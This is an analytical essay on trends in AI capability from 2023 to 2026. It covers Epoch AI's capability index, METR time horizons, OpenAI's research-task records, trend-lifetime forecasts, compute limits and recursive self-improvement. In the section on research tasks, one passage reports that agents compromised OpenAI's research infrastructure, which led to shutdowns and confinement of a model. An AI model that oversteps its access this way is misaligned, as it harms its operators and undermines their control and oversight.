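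### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others, and a line with at most one bend. The other five grow steeper: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Because the time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, an exponential fit to it means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

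To find out which curve forecasts best, the researchers withheld the later data. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. They then added the next model and refitted the curves, repeating this until the data ran out. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the six months after the last model in each fit. Fitting noise doesn't help a flexible curve in this test, whereas Ge and colleagues had scored each curve on the same data they used to fit it.

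Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. A pair of straight lines forecast best overall. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The main results held when the researchers counted only numbered releases from three leading companies, and when they adjusted for companies now releasing models more often.

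WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line forecast its scores best. This may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change of pace. Even if the pace was constant, scores were still rising and had not reached a plateau.

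The method still involves some hindsight. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, and a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for those models.

### The missing sigmoid

None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, and the five steepening curves could not bend downward. The pair of lines and the bent line could have shown a slowdown, but the bent line had only one bend. If that bend marked the acceleration in 2024, the line could not also show a later slowdown. These choices made sense for a study of whether progress had accelerated, but they mean that Epoch AI did not directly test whether progress was levelling off.

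The results count against S-curves that passed their midpoint before 2024. If a measure had done so, straight-line forecasts should have been too high, but progress sped up on three of the four measures. A sigmoid still in its lower half is harder to rule out because it would look much like the steepening curves, and one near its midpoint would look like the straight line for reasoning models.

Later scores provide a rough test of that last possibility. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models climbs from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026. If this were the nearly straight middle of a logistic curve, from 27% to 73% of its total rise, the curve would start at about 123, have its midpoint in July 2025 and level off at about 176. It would reach about 167 in mid-November 2026 and would not reach 174 until spring 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 174 in November 2026. Those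 scores are strong evidence against this S-curve, but not against one with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling.

### The ECI record from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI updated its ECI trends with data from 1 September 2026. These are some of the models that held the record, either overall or among models of their type, when they appeared:

| Release | Model | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
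| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Reasoning | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Reasoning | 150 | Fixed by definition |
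| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Reasoning | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. The line for reasoning models began in September 2024, almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

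An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and found a similar change, from about 8 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) to about 15 (13 to 18). It dated the change to April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models. The date is probably this early because the analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump in September 2024, and the closest fit was a bend some months before.

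If progress had slowed since then, the pace among reasoning models would have fallen. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The pace varies much more over shorter periods. It was only 9.5 points a year between December 2024 and October 2025, so a sceptic that autumn could have reported a marked slowdown, but it rose to 18 points a year over the next eight months.

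The same thing happened in the summer of 2026. By 1 September the June record had stood for nearly three months, while the trend line had risen to 165. By mid-November the line had reached 168, and the 90% prediction interval for the next record was roughly 164 to 174. The actual score was 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. The summer gap was a poor guide to progress in the autumn.

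### Scores that change after publication

The November scores are not strictly comparable with the September trend line. Epoch AI says it estimates all models' scores together, so new results can shift a model's score even when its own results have not changed. Only the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, and Epoch AI may revisit those too.

Such shifts can amount to a month or two of progress. In late July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported ECI scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. In the data from 1 September, they were 161.6 and 162.5. Claude Opus 5 was new in July, so some of its increase may have come from additional test results. The order of models can change too. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's analysis of data to December 2025, but slightly ahead in September 2026. The earlier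 analysis also included more old models.

If another revision of the scale had raised the highest scores by 2 points between September and November, it would account for a third of the gap between 174 and the trend line. The remaining 4 points would be well within the prediction interval. The November scores are therefore good evidence that progress did not stall in 2026, but weaker evidence that it accelerated again.

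The record scores have also become less certain since late 2025. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.1, whose score is close to the fixed point at 150, is 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, which is more than five months of progress at the current pace. The intervals have probably widened because too few of the tests are still hard enough for the strongest models.

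### One speed-up for each company

The industry's record combines the best results of several companies, so one company can stall without affecting it as long as another keeps improving. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

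The changing leader also affects how to interpret nostalgebraist's finding that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up looked industry-wide because OpenAI led for most of the following period. On this account, each company sped up once, but the pace of the record did not double twice.

Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 broadly support this. The table gives the pace between selected models, and each figure depends on two uncertain scores.

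| Company | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
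| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's first figure is misleadingly low because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its time. The rest of the table fits nostalgebraist's description. OpenAI's pace stayed about the same after it sped up, while Anthropic's changed little in 2024 and rose sharply a year later. OpenAI also set 10 of the 13 records among reasoning models, which explains why its trend and the industry's were so hard to tell apart.

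A change of leader can still make the industry's record rise faster. If Anthropic improves by 22 points a year and stays in the lead, the record will rise at the same pace, even though neither company has sped up more than once. Whatever changed at Anthropic in late 2025 would then be enough to explain the faster pace.

### Competing explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's researchers now work much faster because they use AI. nostalgebraist objects that nobody explained OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 this way, because the coding agents of the time were not good enough.

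METR defended the rival explanation in a report based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). On Anthropic's internal version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

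The finding about compute weakens the simplest form of nostalgebraist's explanation, in which Anthropic sped up by spending more and more on reinforcement learning. It does not rule out better training methods or better practice problems as causes. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't fully explain the timing either, since Anthropic had released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven months before its speed-up. Both explanations could be partly right, with reinforcement learning more important at first and AI assistance later. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

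The shape of the change is also uncertain. Zvi writes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that the scores of unreleased models could not. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well. That would mean a smaller lasting acceleration than METR estimated, but still not a slowdown.

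Other commentators doubt that AI assistance has sped up progress much. Todd concluded in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises two later arguments. Ramez Naam wrote in September that the rate of AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet, which fairly describes the ECI between late 2024 and that summer. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but calculate that each unit of it now requires more research spending, which an index plotted against dates does not show.

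### Progress outside mathematics and programming

The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration are not independent. The ECI includes many tests of software and mathematics, while METR's tasks mostly involve software and the mathematics index covers only mathematics. Computers can often check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

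Companies can also train for particular tests, which would inflate their scores. Epoch AI partly guards against selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. This does not help if training has made a model better at the tests than at similar work. If companies have done more of this training each year, the index overstates both the level of capability and its rate of growth.

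The ECI can also look steady when progress in one field has stopped because, unlike a simple average, it gives the least weight to tests on which progress has stalled. If newer models do no better on a test than older ones, the statistical fit gives that test a shallow slope, and its results have little effect on the capability estimates. In a standard least-squares fit, a test that responds half as strongly to capability has about a quarter of the influence. ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.7 times as steep as WeirdML's, so near the middle of its curve an ARC-AGI result would count roughly seven times as much as a WeirdML result. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the tests have in common.

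Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity only partly solve this problem. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level. But Epoch AI adjusts each score to the same scale as the general index, so equal scores in two fields do not mean that AI is equally good at both.

None of this is evidence that progress elsewhere has stopped. Checking that would require tests of other kinds of work that are easy enough for 2023 models and hard enough for 2026 models. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study is the shortage of benchmarks that span so many generations of models, and it would like to add some from outside mathematics and programming.

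## Whether progress on real research work is slower

AI companies can measure progress without benchmarks by using records of the tasks their own researchers give AI agents during ordinary work. OpenAI and Google published figures from these records in 2026. The tasks agents can complete in daily research are clearly much shorter than those they can complete in METR's suite. It is harder to tell whether agents are also improving more slowly in daily research, and the answer depends heavily on the success rate required.

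### How OpenAI measures delegated tasks

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. The tasks are whatever OpenAI's research staff, including managers and infrastructure engineers, asked coding agents to do, not problems designed as a test. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. In September, OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

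On tasks of two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without help |
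|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

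These figures are less exact than they look. METR times people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI relies on estimates. A classifier can also label a plausible but wrong result as correct, and according to TechRadar, work that seems finished sometimes contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also raise the success rate if the messiest tasks are the hardest to judge.

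### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In November 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

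Naam converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every 5 points. The results, roughly 9 and 6 hours, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is being measured. METR bases its task lengths on the time generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced staff, a task it puts at 16 minutes might take METR's programmers as long as 160 minutes, which would reduce the gap to about threefold. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of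 the tenfold correction applies.

Naam's most important claim about the shape of progress is that the gap is widening. He writes that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% task length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Google's chart covers only one period, so it provides no evidence about growth.

Hanania soon used Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to reply to a critic who had cited METR's chart and the ECI as evidence of rapid exponential growth. He presented Naam's chart as a reason to distrust such graphs.

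### A lower level and slower growth

Progress on real research tasks can be as fast as on the benchmark despite a large gap in level. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real research tasks that agents can complete doubled every 3.6 months, METR's recent pace, agents would reach any given length about 18 months later than on the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that even if their own measured levels were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that could do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks.

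OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of growth. METR's formula needs two success rates to fix a curve, and OpenAI gives rates for two bands of task length in both March and October. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these results:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
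| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth is only somewhat slower than METR's trend, which would have produced a 3.8-fold increase over the same seven months. At 80%, growth has almost stopped. Both rows come from the same four numbers, and they differ because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the fitted curve, which put the 80% task length much further below the 50% length. This did not happen on METR's own tasks, and even Witkin, who rejects the chart, grants that the rate of improvement is similar at both thresholds.

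The October figure of 16 minutes happens to match Naam's, but his includes an upward adjustment that this calculation omits. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If the October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% length would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time six months, so a worse result on long tasks would have made progress look faster. The 50% length would have changed only from 133 to 141 minutes. Naam had OpenAI's monthly charts, which cover several bands of length, so his estimate should be more stable.

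The low 80% figure still matters in practice. A researcher who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it needs high reliability, and Naam is right that benchmark charts give a poor idea of how little work agents can do that reliably. An agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks but fails on one in five 15-minute tasks needs constant checking.

Four months is also a very short record. At METR's recent pace, task length should have grown by a factor of about 2.2 between June and October, so the forecast Naam tests covers little more than one doubling. Sampling error alone could hide part of that growth. A 46% success rate from only 50 sessions, the minimum OpenAI accepted in September, has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, though OpenAI's actual samples may be much larger.

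The summer of 2026 was also unusual. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and from 7 August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. These measures may have delayed better agents or made existing ones less effective. Slow progress from June to October could therefore reflect a temporary disruption, the start of a longer slowdown, or neither.

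### Which tasks researchers hand over

Researchers change what they delegate as models improve, so agents in October were given different tasks from agents in March. If staff hand over harder work, success rates can stay flat even as the agents get better. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the longer tasks but not for the higher-level ones. Two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and a researcher who has come to trust an agent will probably give it the harder one.

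Easier experimentation may have the same effect. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that agents worked 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May, and that two thirds of researchers ran at least four at once during peak use. Someone with four agents running can risk starting a task that will probably fail. This increase in use came during almost exactly the period in which Naam found slow growth.

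Changes in the mix of tasks can also exaggerate progress. In its September report, OpenAI highlighted notable growth since January in the use of agents for technical help and monitoring, the tasks they do best. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving serving code. If researchers at first delegated only serving code and later made monitoring 39% of the total, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real change in mix was surely less extreme, and sorting tasks by length removes some of its effect, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the remaining increase came from better models. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that part of the increase might come from changes in what researchers delegate.

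METR had a related problem in its experiments on programmers' productivity, and in February 2026 it decided to redesign the second one because wider use of AI had introduced selection effects. For OpenAI's data, a cleaner test would be to save a sample of requests from March, along with the code as it was then, and give them to October's agents. The March and October agents would then face the same work, so comparing them would show growth even if the absolute success rates remained uncertain.

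### Help that falls short of full autonomy

Agents can have a large effect on research even if their rate of unaided success is low, because people can correct them and let them continue. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. A measure of unaided work misses much of this value. Requiring unaided success is also a stricter test on research work than it appears, because researchers may leave out details and supply them when the agent asks or goes wrong, whereas METR writes its tasks to be self-contained.

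This helps explain an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's statements. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents completed only 35% of half-day to full-day tasks on their own. The later measurement excluded human direction, which the definition of an intern allows.

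Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite their failures. Infobae reports a small survey in which 27 of 28 respondents preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is stronger evidence that imperfect agents can help research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but outsiders cannot check this figure. The finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure, so it does not contradict Naam's claim about messier ones. However, it makes low autonomy weaker evidence that agents contribute little to progress.

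### Work that calls for judgment

METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) adds measurements on longer tasks and on more open-ended ones. The old trend continued on the longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

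Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

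A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because a choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Models could therefore be improving more slowly at such choices, as well as being worse at them. METR's evaluation-design task cannot show whether progress is slower, because it yielded zero useful designs. Like the score of zero on the Erdős problems, this result shows that ability is low, but the rate of growth cannot be measured until some model begins to succeed.

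An earlier METR study does contain evidence about growth. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers* reports that four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models on a popular benchmark. The maintainers approved only 68% of human solutions that the projects had already accepted. After an adjustment for this inconsistency, their approval rate for the AI changes was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests but only about 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard.

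The approval rate also rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. This supports Naam's view that growth on real work lags behind growth on benchmarks. But METR's researchers regard the difference in trend as weaker evidence than the difference in level, and five models reviewed by four people are too few to establish the trend difference firmly. The study also predates the agents in OpenAI's records, since its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025.

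The only evidence of change over time in research judgment comes from interviews. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea of their own had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in post-training and safety monitoring attributed all the main ideas for both models to people.

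## Forecasting how long the growth will last

By the end of 2026 the curve had not clearly begun to flatten, so a forecast of when growth will end needs other evidence. A forecaster can reason only from how long the trend has lasted, or can estimate how long the supply of chips, money, electricity and data will keep growing.

### The Lindy argument

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which the blogger Scott Alexander published in May 2026, recommends Lindy's Law to anyone who regards AI progress as a complete mystery. The rule is that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. Alexander gives the example of a visitor who knows nothing about a geyser except when it last erupted. If that was 100,000 years ago, the visitor has no reason to expect an eruption within the hour. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

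Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote, and he expects it to last about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. This assumes a Pareto distribution, and he admits he does not know what that would mean for AI.

The 22% follows from supposing that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let f be the fraction of that life already over, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A trend of age t then has a total life of t/f. It lasts at least s more years if f is no greater than t/(t + s), so

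P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the trend survives with probability 7/9 and ends sooner with probability 2/9, or 22%.

The median is seven years, because the probability is one half when s = t. The mean is infinite, because the probability falls so slowly that very long lifetimes dominate the average. There is a 1% chance of at least 693 more years, and the central 90% of the distribution runs from about four months to 133 years.

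Alexander says that a process lasts "on average" as long again as it already has, which is true here of the median but not of the mean. For the mean to be seven years, the formula would have to be the square of t/(t + s), which would give a 40% chance of an end within two years and a median of only 2.9 years. The assumption of a random moment is the only part of the argument that favours one formula over the other.

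The choice of starting date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in years, December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010, when training compute was already growing fast | 16.9 | 11% |
| February 2019, GPT-2 | 7.8 | 20% |
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 3.7 | 35% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 2.2 | 47% |
| February 2026, faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.8 | 71% |

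Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. His own reasoning about the geyser supports a later date, because he writes that the median time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. For the ECI, that last change came in September 2024, which gives a nearly 50% chance that the pace since then will change. But the pace could speed up again, or it could fall back to the earlier period's 6 points a year, which would be a slowdown but not a plateau.

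### Trends that age

The usual objection to the formula is that many processes do not become less likely to end as they age. Under the formula, a trend of age t has a 1/(t + 1) chance of ending within the next year, which is 12.5% at age 7 and 6.7% at age 14. Books may follow this pattern, since one that has sold for a century will probably sell next year, but people do not, and neither, probably, does any growth that uses up a limited supply. If the cost of training rises several-fold each year, each year of growth brings it closer to the largest budget anyone can afford.

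The assumption that the question is asked at a random moment in the trend is also doubtful. People pay most attention to a trend when it is most impressive, so someone who hears about it and asks how long it will last is more likely to be near its end than someone asking at a random moment.

The forecast also gives odd results when applied to METR's chart. Models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of these tasks doubled every 3.6 months for seven more years, it would grow by a factor of about ten million, to some 200,000 working years. Either the growth rate or the measure would have to change well before then. With the older doubling time of seven months, task length would reach about 80 working years, which is at least conceivable.

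Alexander presents the rule as a default for people who distrust explicit models, and says that forecasters who do model AI expect scaling to continue at its present rate for another few years. Anyone who thinks the trend is becoming more likely to end is in effect proposing a model of what would end it, and must then say how fast each input is running short.

### Compute, money, power and data

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. Developers used more chips at once, bought better ones and ran them for longer. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and the largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI thinks these trends will probably continue through 2030.

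Longer training runs will probably stop contributing before that. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of all scaling since 2018, and removing that third on a logarithmic scale would reduce growth to 2.9-fold a year. However, its forecast of power demand includes continued growth in run length of 10% to 20% a year, which would keep total growth near fourfold. Developers could also make up the difference by buying more chips.

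They would then compete for a supply that grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Suppose the largest training run uses a tenth of all capacity, and the number of chips it needs grows 3.6-fold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold. The run would need every chip after about seven years, and developers would have stopped long before, because they also need chips for experiments and customers.

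Money sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will need a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025 and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It considers this affordable if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year. But if costs grow 3.5-fold a year while revenue triples, the share of revenue spent on them will double in four and a half years. The trend soon becomes implausible after 2030, since an investment of $300 billion that kept growing 3.5-fold a year would exceed $3.6 trillion two years later.

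Epoch AI expects training runs of that size to draw gigawatts of power, nearly as much as a large city uses on average. Local opposition may make the data centres hard to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

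Data is the hardest of these inputs to forecast, because developers can now manufacture some of it. Epoch AI says they can overcome a shortage with synthetic data and with images, sound and video. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer. AI can generate mathematics problems and keep only those with correct solutions, but most other work has no such filter. Developers may therefore need methods that learn from fewer examples. A shortage of data could flatten progress in other fields while AI keeps improving at its present pace in mathematics and programming.

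### A forecast for slower compute growth

These limits suggest that compute growth will fall from fivefold a year to perhaps threefold before it stops. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how such a slowdown would affect METR's chart.

In their model, the time horizon depends on the product AC, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods stretch each unit of compute. Developers raise A through experiments, and the model assumes that compute for experiments is the only thing in short supply. After a transition of some months, A then grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If the time horizon is proportional to AC raised to a power a, and both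 kinds of compute grow at a rate g, then

growth rate of the time horizon = a(1 + λ/β)g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same methods and differed mainly in compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% when the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. The line levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

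Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI systems will reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, whereas the trend alone implies 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require falls after the slowdown.

The projected dates are already outdated. A working month is about four times a working week, or two doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach one-month tasks around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The fixed ratio between compute and time horizons has not held either, since time horizons began growing faster after 2024 while training compute stayed on its earlier trend. Slower growth in compute could still slow progress from whatever pace it has reached by then. If compute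 growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, which is roughly half on a logarithmic scale, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 7.2 months.

### A gain that comes only once

Part of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from a one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning. If total training compute grows fivefold a year and the share devoted to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years, reinforcement learning compute grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so reinforcement learning compute can grow hardly any faster than the total. If capability followed the logarithm of this compute, progress from this source would drop to less than half its earlier pace, even though no input had run out.

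If time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven during such a spurt, after two years they are about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The gain remains after growth returns to its old pace.

Some people who made this argument early in 2026 expected seven-month doublings to return by the end of the year or in 2027. Those doublings had not returned by November. This is evidence against a simple version of the argument, but pretraining had also begun to improve faster, which may have hidden the end of the one-time gain. The calculation also counts only the amount of compute. Better practice problems or training methods could increase the gain from each unit of compute after the share has stopped rising.

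### When AI research speeds itself up

The forecasts so far are based on people doing the research, with compute as their main tool. If AI does a growing share of the work, progress could continue or accelerate after the other inputs stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which capability grows faster and faster without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of new efficiency discovered each year by E%, once all its effects are included. If E is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if E is greater than 1, growth accelerates.

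E is the sum of two effects. The first is how past discoveries change the difficulty of later ones. In most industries they make later discoveries harder, which keeps this effect well below 1. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up the search for algorithms. Automating all research does not by itself guarantee acceleration, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

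To put numbers on the condition, the researchers rewrite it as a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are assumed to be threefold a year, so the return is 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when effective compute rises by a factor of e, which is equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase. One more ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

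The researchers estimate the actual figure at 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview, and the researchers spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is probably too high, which would put the true figure below 9%, but they also think the figure is rising.

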